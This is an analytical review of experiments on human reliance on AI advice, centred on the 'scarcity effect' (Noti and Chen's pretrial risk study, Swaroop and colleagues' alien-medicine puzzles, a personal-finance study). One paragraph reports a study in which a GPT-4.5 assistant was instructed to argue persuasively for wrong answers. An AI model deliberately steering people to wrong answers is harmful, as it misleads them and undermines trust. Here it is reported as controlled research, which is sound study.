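# The scarcity effect: does showing AI advice less often make people rely on it more?

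## What counts as relying too much on AI advice, and how is it measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. Doctors get such recommendations when diagnosing patients, and American judges see computed risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Most of these systems offer a recommendation on every case. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) offered advice on only some cases and found that people tended to follow it more strongly the less often they got it, which they called the "scarcity effect". Whether this effect is desirable depends on whether the advice was worth following and on what "following" means.

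*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes an experiment based on checking moles at home. Participants looked at photographs of 15 skin spots, three of them melanomas and twelve harmless moles, and judged whether each was cancerous or benign. After each first answer, they saw an image classifier's verdict and could change their own. The classifier was right on 12 of the 15 spots. It missed one melanoma and misclassified two harmless moles as cancerous. A participant who disagreed with the classifier therefore had good reason to reconsider, but couldn't be sure that its verdict was correct.

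### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with a questionnaire about how much confidence a person has in the AI or its recommendation. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the person's final answer follows the recommendation. Many studies have treated the two as interchangeable. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was bad at mathematics but used it anyway because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

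Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured both how likely people said they were to follow an assistant's advice and whether they followed it. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants learned the right answer after each one. At the end, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Their average rating was 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an assistant that had been right four times. Yet on the fifth question, 61% of the group whose assistant had been wrong adopted the answer it argued for.

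That 61% overstates the effect of the assistant's advice. The researchers had picked a fifth question on which the participant was very unsure, and they estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. The assistant also had instructions to persuade and could argue back. In a later experiment, on questions that participants had answered confidently and correctly, 42% of people switched after a conversation and only 17% after a one-line hint. Still, low trust clearly did not stop people from following the advice.

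Trust predicts reliance, but only loosely. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, then looked at what they did on the next one. Across three set-ups, trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people switched to the AI's answer. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But those correlations pool everyone who gave the same trust rating, which hides a lot of individual variation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relates participants' trust-scale scores to their tendency to follow the AI, and reports a correlation of only 0.425. So a study that finds people trust an AI more when it sometimes stays silent hasn't shown that they follow it more.

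### When reliance is too much

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on a single right rate of accepting AI advice, so they usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. Overreliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, or worse than another available answer. For example, if a classifier labels a melanoma benign and someone who found it suspicious changes their answer to "benign", they have overrelied on the classifier. Underreliance is rejecting a recommendation that would have improved the answer. Appropriate reliance is following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

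Suppose a person thinks a melanoma is benign, and an AI classifier then says the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found them split on whether such cases count as overreliance. Ten used an older scheme that counts any final agreement with wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten excluded cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the advice may have changed nothing.

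There are other definitions of overreliance. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, describe it as following AI advice even when it contradicts the available information and one's own assessment. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to a series of decisions. If an AI is right on 70% of cases, a person who follows more than 70% of its recommendations is overrelying. The case-by-case definition suits experiments on withheld advice better because it ties each error to a recommendation that a participant saw.

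However, this measure can count overreliance even when a person follows a reasonable policy. Someone who can tell nothing from photographs of moles would get 12 of 15 answers right by always agreeing with the classifier, which is far better than guessing. The other three answers would count as overreliance in hindsight, but the policy is hard to fault if all errors are equally bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by separating the probability that people follow the AI from their ability to tell one situation from another, and by comparing them with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. A high overreliance count can come from too much deference or from being unable to spot the bad advice.

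### Putting numbers on it

When people give estimates, such as the probability that a mole is cancerous, researchers can measure how far they move. Noti and Chen use a quantity called advice influence:

advice influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 60%, and the person settles on 50%, they have moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the influence is 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it exactly. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and overshooting it gives a value above 1. In Noti and Chen's data, 86.2% of values lay between 0 and 1, but the full range was −6 to 5. Extreme values can easily occur when the first estimate is close to the AI's. For example, a person who starts at 60%, sees 70% and drops to 0% scores −6.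 If the two estimates are equal, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

The acceptance rate is cruder but easier to interpret. Among cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, it is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Some papers call it the switch rate or switch fraction. For a choice between "cancerous" and "benign", no finer measure is available unless people are also asked how confident they are. For numerical estimates, the acceptance rate loses information because it ignores partial changes. A person who moves from 20% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60% is counted as not accepting the advice.

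Unlike those two measures, Srinivasan and Thomason's overreliance rate accounts for whether the advice was right. It is the share of cases in which the person switched to the wrong answer, out of those where the person first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong. Their underreliance rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person did not switch, out of those where the AI was right.

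The overreliance rate depends on which cases are included. Suppose a person receives three wrong recommendations. They had already made the same mistake on the first, switched to the wrong answer on the second, and kept their own answer on the third. Counting every final agreement with wrong advice gives a rate of two out of three, or 67%. Counting switches only among cases where the person first disagreed with the advice gives one out of two, or 50%. Two experiments can therefore report different rates for identical behaviour, so it is safer to compare groups within an experiment than percentages across experiments.

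### Before or after the first answer

Advice influence and the acceptance rate both require a first answer, which people give only in some experiments. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, call the two designs AI-before, where the recommendation appears together with the case, and AI-after, where the person answers first, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer.

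Reliance is harder to measure when people see the AI's advice before they answer. If the classifier labels a mole "benign" and a person answers "benign", the researcher can't tell whether the person deferred to the classifier or would have given that answer anyway. A comparison group working without AI shows how often people make the same mistakes unaided, but only as a group average, so it can't show whether someone deferred on a particular mole. This is largely why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected an initial answer before showing the advice.

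Asking people for a first answer can change the behaviour under study, though. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and that those who do give a first answer may anchor on it. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier evidence that showing advice only after a first answer (AI-after) reduces overreliance. They also cite a concern that it reduces useful reliance, because experts who have already worked through a case may pay less attention to the recommendation. Results from AI-after studies may therefore not hold for a product that shows its advice immediately.

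### Advice on every case, or only on some

Under constant presentation, the AI gives advice on every case. Under partial presentation, it gives advice on only some cases, and the rule that picks them is the advising policy. A policy can be random or designed to pick the cases where advice will help. Some systems also tell the user when they are withholding advice, which is known as abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on personal-finance decisions in which one group sometimes saw the message "No advice available" in place of a recommendation.

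Mixed presentation is a form of partial presentation in which cases vary at random between no advice, AI-before and AI-after. Swaroop and colleagues used it with logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Mixed presentation differs from constant AI-before in two ways, because some advice is missing and people must sometimes answer before seeing the advice. If people treat AI-before advice differently in the mixed condition, either difference could be the cause.

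### Following more is not deciding better

Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten moles, and a person's first answers are also right on seven. They agree on four moles, and both are right on all four. They disagree on the other six, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The AI is right on three of these and the person on the other three. Each time the person switches to the AI's answer, they gain a correct answer if the AI is right and lose one if it is wrong. Here are four possible outcomes.

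| Good advice accepted (of 3) | Bad advice accepted (of 3) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance rate | Final answers correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 83% | 100% | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 10 |

The acceptance rate doubles from the first row to the second, but accuracy stays the same. In the third row, acceptance rises again and accuracy falls. The last row has a perfect score with a moderate acceptance rate, because the score there depends on which advice the person accepted.

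Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary among people who follow AI advice equally often. If an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases, a person who follows exactly seven of its recommendations can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven. They also show that if people can't tell good advice from bad and follow or override it blindly, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice they follow, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. With the 70% AI, following half the advice gives 50% correct on average, and following all of it gives 70%. A rise in acceptance therefore doesn't prove harm, even when it means people follow more wrong recommendations.

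Some experiments are designed so that accepting advice does not affect accuracy. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, each financial question had two good options, and if a participant had already chosen one, the final recommendations were always for the other. Accepting the advice then meant swapping a good answer for an equally good one, so for those participants the design isolated willingness to follow advice.

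People may value advice more when it becomes rarer. Noti and Chen conjecture that people become habituated to constant recommendations but see an occasional one as worth attending to. If so, advice influence and acceptance should rise as advice becomes less frequent, for wrong recommendations as well as right ones unless people can tell them apart.

Showing advice less often could instead reduce reliance. People have to answer the cases without advice on their own, which might keep them in the habit of thinking for themselves and make them depend less on the AI when it does give advice. If so, they should accept a smaller share of the advice they see, and the overreliance rate should fall too.

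## What did the experiment that named the scarcity effect find, and what does it prove?

Noti and Chen asked 1,096 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to assess 50 American criminal defendants each. Participants estimated the probability that each defendant would violate the terms of release if a court let them go before trial. They always made a first estimate on their own. Then, depending on their group and the case, they either moved on or saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise theirs. All the advice was therefore AI-after, whereas its timing varied in Swaroop and colleagues' mixed presentation.

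The algorithm and the cases came from earlier work by Chen and her Harvard colleague Ben Green, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They trained the algorithm on the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Of these, 29.8% committed a violation, meaning they either failed to appear in court or were arrested again before their trial. The algorithm estimates the risk of a violation from a defendant's age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any previous failure to appear. Given one defendant who went on to commit a violation and one who did not, it rates the first as riskier about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is typical of the tools used in American courts, and it means the advice was useful but would often be wrong.

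Green and Chen drew 300 defendants with known outcomes from the same records, and participants judged some of them. The participants were members of the public, not judges, so their use of the algorithm's estimates is only indirect evidence of how courts use risk scores.

### Five ways of giving advice

Participants in the No Advice treatment gave their own estimates and never saw the algorithm's. Participants in Update saw the algorithm's estimate after every first estimate they made, so Update is the constant presentation in this experiment. It was a strong benchmark because Green and Chen had compared five ways of showing people the algorithm's estimates, and Update produced the most accurate predictions for both defendants and loan applicants.

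The other three treatments used partial presentation. In Random, participants had a 30% chance of seeing the algorithm's estimate when their own first estimate differed from it, and saw no advice when the two matched. They saw advice in about 25% of cases, which implies that their first estimates matched the algorithm's about one time in six. Matches can easily be that common if people answer in steps of ten percentage points, as they did in Green and Chen's experiments.

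The Omniscient policy showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was closer to the defendant's real outcome than the participant's estimate was. No real system could do this, since nobody knows the outcome at the time of the decision, but it serves as a benchmark for how well a policy could choose when to show advice.

The Learned treatment tried to make the same choice without knowing the outcome. The risk algorithm predicts what a defendant will do, and a second model, the advising policy, predicts whether showing that estimate to this participant will help. Noti and Chen trained the policy on predictions from an earlier experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *Disparate Interactions*. They labelled each prediction according to whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person, then fitted a random forest to predict that label. A random forest builds many decision trees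 on random portions of the data and pools their votes. In the new experiment, the policy used the participant's first estimate in deciding whether to show advice.

Judging from the labelling rule and the share of violators, Learned and Update probably differed in the kind of advice people saw as well as the amount. When the person and the algorithm give different risk estimates, the higher one is closer to the truth if the defendant violates, and the lower one is closer otherwise. For example, if the person puts the risk at 30% and the algorithm puts it at 50%, the algorithm is closer only if the defendant violates. Only 32.3% of the 300 defendants violated, so a policy that shows advice when the algorithm is more likely than not to be closer will mostly show estimates that are lower than the participant's. It will show a higher one only for defendants with more than a 50% chance of violating.

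When Green and Chen showed people the algorithm's estimate together with the case, its influence towards higher estimates was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The difference shrank to 0.07 in their Update treatment, so showing AI advice after people make their own estimate may reduce this disparity. Still, Random is the better treatment to compare with Update, because chance determined which disagreements would bring advice.

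### How far people moved

Noti and Chen measured responsiveness by advice influence and by the acceptance rate.

| Treatment | When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Advice influence | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | On every case | 0.321 | 30.5% |
| Random | On 30% of cases where the estimates differed | 0.769 | 68.3% |
| Learned | When the policy predicted it would help | 0.810 | 73.5% |
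| Omniscient | When it was closer to the real outcome | 0.787 | 72.3% |

Someone who first puts the risk at 20% and then sees an estimate of 60% would end up at about 33% with the average influence in Update, and at about 51% with the average influence in Random.

Better advice can't explain much of this difference. The Random treatment chose when to show advice at random, regardless of whether the algorithm would help, yet influence was 0.448 higher than in Update. Under the Learned policy, which was designed to pick cases where the algorithm would help, influence was only another 0.041 higher. In Omniscient, people saw only estimates that were better than their own, and they followed those only slightly more than the randomly chosen ones.

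If the acceptance rate and average influence cover the same cases, most of the gap in influence between the treatments comes from how often people adopted the algorithm's exact estimate. Adopting it counts as an influence of 1, so the 68.3% of cases in Random in which people did so contribute 0.683 to the overall influence of 0.769. The remaining 0.086 comes from the other 31.7% of cases, in which people must have moved about 27% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate on average. In Update, the same subtraction leaves 0.016 spread over 69.5% of cases, or about 2% of the way. So people in Update mostly either adopted the algorithm's estimate or roughly kept their own.

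Other research suggests that the high figures here are the unusual ones. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants who gave a first estimate, received advice and could then revise. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Update's 0.321 is at the bottom of that range, while the partial treatments are far above the top. This comparison can't rule out that constant advice reduces reliance. Research on advice-taking has usually assumed an advisor who always gives an opinion, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out, so any such effect may have lowered the figures in many of those datasets too.

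But the meta-analysis does give a sense of scale. The only unique predictor of how far people moved toward the advice was information suggesting how good it was. People moved 16 percentage points further when the advisor sounded good than when it sounded poor. The gap between Update and Random is 45 points. If frequency alone produced that gap, it would be an exceptionally powerful influence on advice-taking, which is a reason to check what else differed between the two groups.

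### The screens were different too

The appendix to Noti and Chen's paper shows that the groups saw different wording. In the partial treatments, the advice came from an "algorithmic assistant", and participants could choose to accept its estimate or edit their own. In Update, participants could keep their answer or change it. An option to "accept" the algorithm's estimate could encourage people to follow it more than an option to "keep" their own answer would. Noti and Chen concede that the gap between the treatments may have causes other than frequency.

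An option to accept the algorithm's estimate could plausibly raise outright adoption, which accounts for most of the gap. Calling the algorithm an assistant might also have changed people's view of how good it was, which Bailey and colleagues' results suggest would matter.

There is some evidence that the way advice is presented can change how much people rely on it, even when they get it equally often. In one of Green and Chen's treatments, participants saw the algorithm's estimate on every case and learned the real outcome after each prediction. On the first defendant, before any feedback, 42.9% of participants in that treatment gave the same estimate as the algorithm. Over the next 39, the average was 26.4%, a drop of more than a third. Many people seem to have responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by making more extreme predictions, such as 0% or 100%.

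Another of Green and Chen's treatments, however, suggests that making agreement easy may increase it less than one would guess. They filled in the answer form with the algorithm's estimate in advance, so that agreeing took no effort. Accuracy was not significantly different from when people saw the same estimate beside an empty form. Across their treatments, average accuracy rose with how often people matched the algorithm, so a large increase in matching should have changed accuracy noticeably. Neither result tests the wording that Noti and Chen used, though, and no treatment in Noti and Chen's experiment combined advice on every case with the option to accept or edit, so comparing Update with Random can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the frequency.

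That comparison is also difficult to interpret because people who see the algorithm's estimate 50 times have many more chances to learn how it works than people who see it 12 or 13 times. If they come to answer more like the algorithm, their disagreements with it will be smaller, and they will have little reason to change their estimates. Under the payment scheme in Green and Chen's experiments, raising an estimate from 30% to a true risk of 40% added a twentieth of a cent to the expected payment, while raising one from 10% to a true risk of 50% added 16 times as much. Someone who ignores ten-point differences and responds to large ones would look much less influenced in Update even if the frequency of advice had no direct effect on them.

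### The correlation inside the Random group

Noti and Chen's evidence for an effect of frequency comes from within a single treatment, Random, where everyone saw the same wording but some people happened to receive more advice than others. Those who received more advice tended to follow it less. Advice frequency correlated with influence at −0.29 and with acceptance at −0.23. Noti and Chen call this correlation the scarcity effect.

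Squaring the correlations shows that differences in how often participants saw advice were associated with about 8% of the variation in its influence and about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Most of the variation between participants was therefore unrelated to frequency. But the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. If a fifth of the participants, or about 220 people, were in Random, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with influence runs from roughly −0.41 to −0.16, which excludes zero.

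How often participants saw advice depended partly on how often they already agreed with the algorithm, because advice never appeared when their first estimate equalled the algorithm's. People who saw a lot of advice may therefore have been different at the outset from people who saw little, which weakens the correlation as evidence of cause and effect. It would be good evidence if the 30% draw were the only reason some people saw more advice than others, since nothing about a person could affect the draw.

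Suppose one participant in Random is impressed by the algorithm, notices that it gives high estimates to young defendants with a previous failure to appear, and starts doing the same. Her first estimates match the algorithm's in 20 of the 50 cases. She can get advice only on the other 30, and with a 30% chance on each, she sees about nine recommendations. Another participant has no interest in the algorithm's advice and matches it only five times, so he can get advice on 45 cases and sees 13 or 14 recommendations. She sees less advice than he does and follows more of it, but the frequency of advice doesn't change how either of them responds. She sees fewer recommendations because her willingness to follow the algorithm leads her to match it more often.

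This reversed explanation is an inference from the design, not something Noti and Chen found, but Green and Chen's results give it some support. Participants in their Update treatment gave better first estimates than people who never saw the algorithm, though both groups made those estimates without help. For defendants, the first estimates kept improving over the 40 cases. For loans, they improved sharply after a single case, so people may learn something from only a few recommendations. Green and Chen concluded that the algorithm had been training its users.

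The problem can arise even if people learn nothing, because some will have judged defendants in much the same way as the algorithm from the start. They would match it more often and so see less advice, and the advice they did see might strike them as sensible. Someone with quite different views about what makes a defendant risky would see more advice and find more of it unconvincing.

The size of the correlation puts some limit on how much these explanations can account for. Matching could influence only part of the variation in frequency, because the draw determined the rest. Suppose the share of cases on which participants matched the algorithm had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For matching to produce the whole correlation of −0.29, the match rate and advice influence would have to correlate at nearly 0.5. That is possible, especially if the same receptiveness drives both,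 but it is a strong relationship between two noisy measures of behaviour. Matching seems more likely to account for some of the scarcity effect than for all of it.

### From 25% to 100%

If frequency changes how people respond, and the different wording made no difference, then the relationship within Random should also predict what happens in Update, where people saw advice on every case. We can check this with arithmetic, although we have to assume one of the figures.

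Going from Random to Update, frequency rises from 25% to 100% and influence falls from 0.769 to 0.321. On a straight line, the slope is

(0.321 − 0.769) / (1.00 − 0.25) ≈ −0.6,

so each additional ten percentage points of frequency would lower influence by about 0.06.

The slope inside Random comes from the correlation and from how widely the two quantities vary between people:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of influence / standard deviation of frequency).

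If frequency varied only by chance, its standard deviation over 50 cases would be about √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or 0.06, which is about three recommendations around an average of 12 or 13. If influence has a standard deviation of 0.27 between participants, which is plausible for averages of a quantity that mostly lies between 0 and 1, the slope is −0.29 × 0.27 / 0.06, or about −1.3. That is more than twice as steep as the slope needed to explain the gap between the treatments. Extending the line to 100% gives 0.769 − 1.3 × 0.75, or about −0.2, which would mean that people in Update moved away from the advice on average, but they moved about a third of the way towards it.

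The result depends on how much frequency varied. If people differed in how often they matched the algorithm, frequency would have varied more than it would by chance alone, and the slope would be gentler. The table keeps the assumed spread in influence at 0.27.

| Standard deviation of advice frequency | Slope inside Random | Predicted influence at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (chance only) | −1.3 | −0.21 |
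| 8 points | −1.0 | 0.03 |
| 10 points | −0.8 | 0.18 |
| 13 points | −0.6 | 0.32 |

The last row agrees with the result in Update, but its spread of 13 points is hardly achievable. Participants matched the algorithm on about a sixth of cases overall, so a spread that wide would require roughly a sixth of them to match it every time and the rest never to match it. Those who always matched would see no advice, so they would have no influence score to include in the correlation.

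In the table's top row, only the draw made people's frequencies differ, so a correlation there would be trustworthy evidence of causation, but this row gives the worst prediction for Update. The predictions improve with each row further down only because more of the variation in frequency comes from how often people agreed with the algorithm, and for that part causation might run in the opposite direction.

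A different assumption about influence would change all the slopes in proportion. For the chance-only slope to fall to −0.6, participants' average influence would need a standard deviation of only about 0.12. Each person's average came from a dozen or so recommendations, most of which they either adopted outright or didn't, so the averages would vary by nearly this much even if everyone were equally receptive. People would therefore have to be almost equally receptive, which is hard to believe.

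The scarcity effect could still be causal. The correlation is uncertain enough that, at its weaker end, the chance-only slope is about −0.7 and the prediction for Update is 0.23. The relationship also need not be a straight line, since going from 10 recommendations to 15 might matter more than going from 40 to 45. If influence started with the same steep slope at 25% and fell by a constant proportion with each extra recommendation, it would reach about 0.22 at 100%, which isn't far from the real figure. So a single causal curve could fit both results, but somebody would have to choose its shape to fit, using only the narrow range of frequencies inside Random and one distant point from a group with different wording. The gap between the treatments therefore adds little support to a causal reading of the correlation.

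### How to find out

Noti and Chen's data are public, and one further analysis could do much to show whether seeing advice less often made people follow it more. It would measure how often each person saw advice as a share of their disagreements with the algorithm, rather than of all 50 cases. A random draw decided which disagreements came with advice, so this share averages 30% however often a person matches the algorithm, and differs between people only by chance. Someone with 40 disagreements would typically see between 9 and 15 recommendations. If people who happened to see fewer followed more of what they saw, then frequency was the cause. If the relationship disappeared, agreement with the algorithm would be the likelier explanation. An even better test would check whether chance differences in the first 25 cases predict influence in the last 25, so that the cause comes clearly before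 the effect.

A clear relationship in that analysis would be convincing, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret. If the true slope were −1.3, the correlation with luck would be about as strong as the one Noti and Chen reported, and 220 people would be plenty to detect it. If the true slope were −0.6, the correlation would be only about −0.13, and a sample of 220 would detect it about half the time. The analysis could therefore miss an effect large enough to explain the whole gap between Random and Update.

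A new experiment could avoid this by assigning the frequencies. Participants would get advice on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, drawn without regard to their first estimates. Every group would see the same description of the algorithm and the same response options. At the end, everyone would get advice on every case in an identical set, and the researchers would measure reliance on those cases. Using four frequencies would also show how reliance changes as advice becomes more frequent. A second 100% group with the Update wording would show how much of the original gap came from differences between the screens.

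Wolczynski and colleagues compared two frequencies of AI advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions. One group received advice on all eight, and the other received it on all but two, which were chosen at random from the third to sixth decisions. The researchers measured acceptance only on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice under the same rules. Each group also read a description of how its AI gave advice, and the two descriptions used parallel wording and listed similar benefits.

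If acceptance changes linearly with frequency between Random and Update, cutting the frequency from 100% to 75% in this experiment should raise acceptance by about 13 percentage points. Wolczynski and colleagues report acceptance separately for people who considered themselves financially expert and for everyone else. The average across both groups, weighted by size, is about 64% whether the AI always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Acceptance rose among the self-described experts and fell slightly among the rest, but there was no general increase of the size that Noti and Chen's results would suggest.

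The experiment isn't a decisive test of the scarcity effect. Missing two recommendations out of eight may not make advice feel scarce, and choosing between financial products is unlike estimating a probability. The groups also differed in more than how often they got advice. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to change their answer, even if their first choice was already a good one. The group that got less advice had also read that the AI would make recommendations when its input was likely to help, which could make any recommendation seem more important. Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately combined this explanation with the missing advice because real users would normally encounter them together. Isolating the effect of frequency would require giving every group the same explanation.

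### Following more of what?

Even if an effect of frequency were proven, that would not show whether people relied on the advice too much. Noti and Chen did not measure trust or overreliance separately, and their two measures of responsiveness do not account for whether the advice was right.

Comparing the Omniscient and Random treatments gives a rough estimate of how often people accepted bad advice. In Omniscient, all the advice was better than people's first estimates, and they accepted 72.3% of it. In Random, the advice was a mix of good and bad, and they accepted 68.3%. If people in Random accepted good advice at the same rate as people in Omniscient, and between half and 70% of the advice in Random was good, then they accepted roughly 60% to 64% of the bad advice. On those assumptions, they could barely tell good advice from bad. This would fit Green and Chen's finding, in their own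 Update treatment, that the algorithm's influence on a prediction had no significant relationship with how accurate the algorithm turned out to be.

"Bad" means only that the algorithm's estimate was further from the outcome than the participant's, which nobody could have known at the time. We also can't do the same calculation for Update from the acceptance rates, because no group saw only good advice under constant presentation. If people in Update were equally unable to tell good advice from bad, they would have accepted only about 30% of the bad advice, half as much as in Random.

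## Do people follow wrong advice more often when assistance comes and goes?

Noti and Chen's results give only an indirect estimate of how often people accepted bad advice. A logic puzzle allows a firmer test because the researchers know the right answer and control how often the AI is wrong. Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023) built such a puzzle and tested it in six small pilot studies, reported in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*. With Krzysztof Gajos, they then used it in the two larger experiments of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, which compared constant with mixed presentation.

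### Prescribing for aliens

Participants play a doctor who must choose one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Every alien comes with a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. In one puzzle, the alien has a migraine, brain fog, thirst, bloating and vomiting. Under its rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and a patient with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure should get tranquillisers. Tranquillisers are the best answer because the reasoning that leads to them uses four of the five symptoms. Vitamins are also correct, but they follow from a different chain of rules that uses only three symptoms, so they are "suboptimal". The other three medicines are wrong because they require symptoms that the alien doesn't have.

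The AI recommended a medicine and gave one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a suboptimal one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Its first two recommendations were always the best ones, because earlier research had found that early mistakes can make people reluctant to use an AI. Participants got no feedback on their answers after the practice puzzles.

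Swaroop and colleagues included suboptimal medicines to detect when people accept adequate advice without looking for something better. If the AI recommends vitamins, for example, a participant can quickly confirm that vitamins are allowed and stop there. The overreliance rate in these experiments is therefore the share of suboptimal and wrong recommendations that matched the person's final answer. It also counts matches from people who would have chosen vitamins anyway, but that should inflate the rate by a similar amount in every group.

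The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no AI, constant AI-before, constant AI-after or mixed presentation.

Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down to the end of their shift, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. They could keep treating the alien after the 60 seconds ran out. Participants without time pressure saw no timers, but they also had a fixed period in which to treat as many aliens as possible. The best performer in each condition won a $3 bonus.

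### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts with the timers alternately on and off. This was a poor way to study time pressure, because people who had worked a shift with timers kept working fast when the timers were off. In the second experiment, 316 new participants worked for 20 minutes without a break, either with timers throughout or with none.

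| Overreliance rate | Experiment 1, no timers | Experiment 1, timers | Experiment 2, no timers | Experiment 2, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-before | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

Each figure has a standard error of four to six percentage points, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be chance. In experiment 1, the only significant differences were between mixed and AI-after, both with timers (p = 0.004) and without (p = 0.007). These differences are weak evidence about scarcity because the mixed condition, unlike AI-after, includes AI-before cases, and people generally overrely more when they see the advice first. Comparing mixed with constant AI-before is a better test, and that gap was eight or nine points and not significant.

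In experiment 2, overreliance did not differ significantly between the three AI conditions when there were no timers (p = 0.10). With timers, people in the constant AI-before condition, who got advice on every case, followed more of the poor advice than people in either of the other two (p = 0.04 for both). The overall figures show no scarcity effect in either experiment.

### Inside the mixed condition

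The overall figure for the mixed condition is a poor measure of the scarcity effect because it combines AI-before and AI-after cases. Swaroop and colleagues therefore compared only the AI-before cases from the mixed condition with those from the constant AI-before condition. Participants in both groups saw the same thing on these cases, and only the surrounding cases differed.

They had predicted more overreliance in the mixed condition both with and without timers, but they found it only without timers (p = 0.001).

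They report no overreliance rate for the AI-before cases in the mixed condition, but we can estimate one. About half the advice there was AI-before and half was AI-after, so the overall rate should be roughly the average of the two. If people treated AI-after advice as they did in the constant AI-after condition, where the rate was 36%, then

50% = (AI-before rate + 36%) / 2,

which gives an AI-before rate of 64%. The rate under constant AI-before was 41%, so the scarcity effect would be about 23 percentage points. That is a big difference, and it fits the reported p-value. There were about 46 people in each of these groups, and with standard errors like those in the table, a gap of 23 points would give a p-value of about 0.001.

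This result comes from very few decisions, however. Participants in the mixed condition took 76 seconds per puzzle without timers, so they finished about 16 in 20 minutes. Roughly five of those were AI-before cases, and in about two of them the AI recommended something other than the best medicine. The typical participant's overreliance rate for this test could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Across the whole group, the test included around 100 suboptimal or wrong recommendations, compared with nearly 300 under constant AI-before. Chance alone would still rarely produce a p-value of 0.001, so the evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

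It is also unclear how much of the extra overreliance involved wrong advice, because the published rates for these two experiments don't separate wrong recommendations from suboptimal ones. Both kinds were equally common, so an overreliance rate of 50% could mean that people followed half of each, or all of the suboptimal ones and none of the wrong ones. The difference matters because prescribing vitamins when tranquillisers would be better is a much smaller mistake than prescribing a medicine the alien shouldn't have.

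### Scarcity or variety?

The mixed condition still gave advice on two thirds of the cases. If acceptance changes linearly between Noti and Chen's Random and Update treatments, cutting advice from 100% to 67% of cases would raise acceptance by about 17 points. The 23-point increase in overreliance is at least that large, although acceptance and overreliance are different measures.

By contrast, Wolczynski and colleagues cut advice to 75% of cases, nearly as big a reduction, and average acceptance hardly changed. The tasks were very different, so the results could differ for many reasons, but something other than the missing advice may have increased overreliance in the mixed condition.

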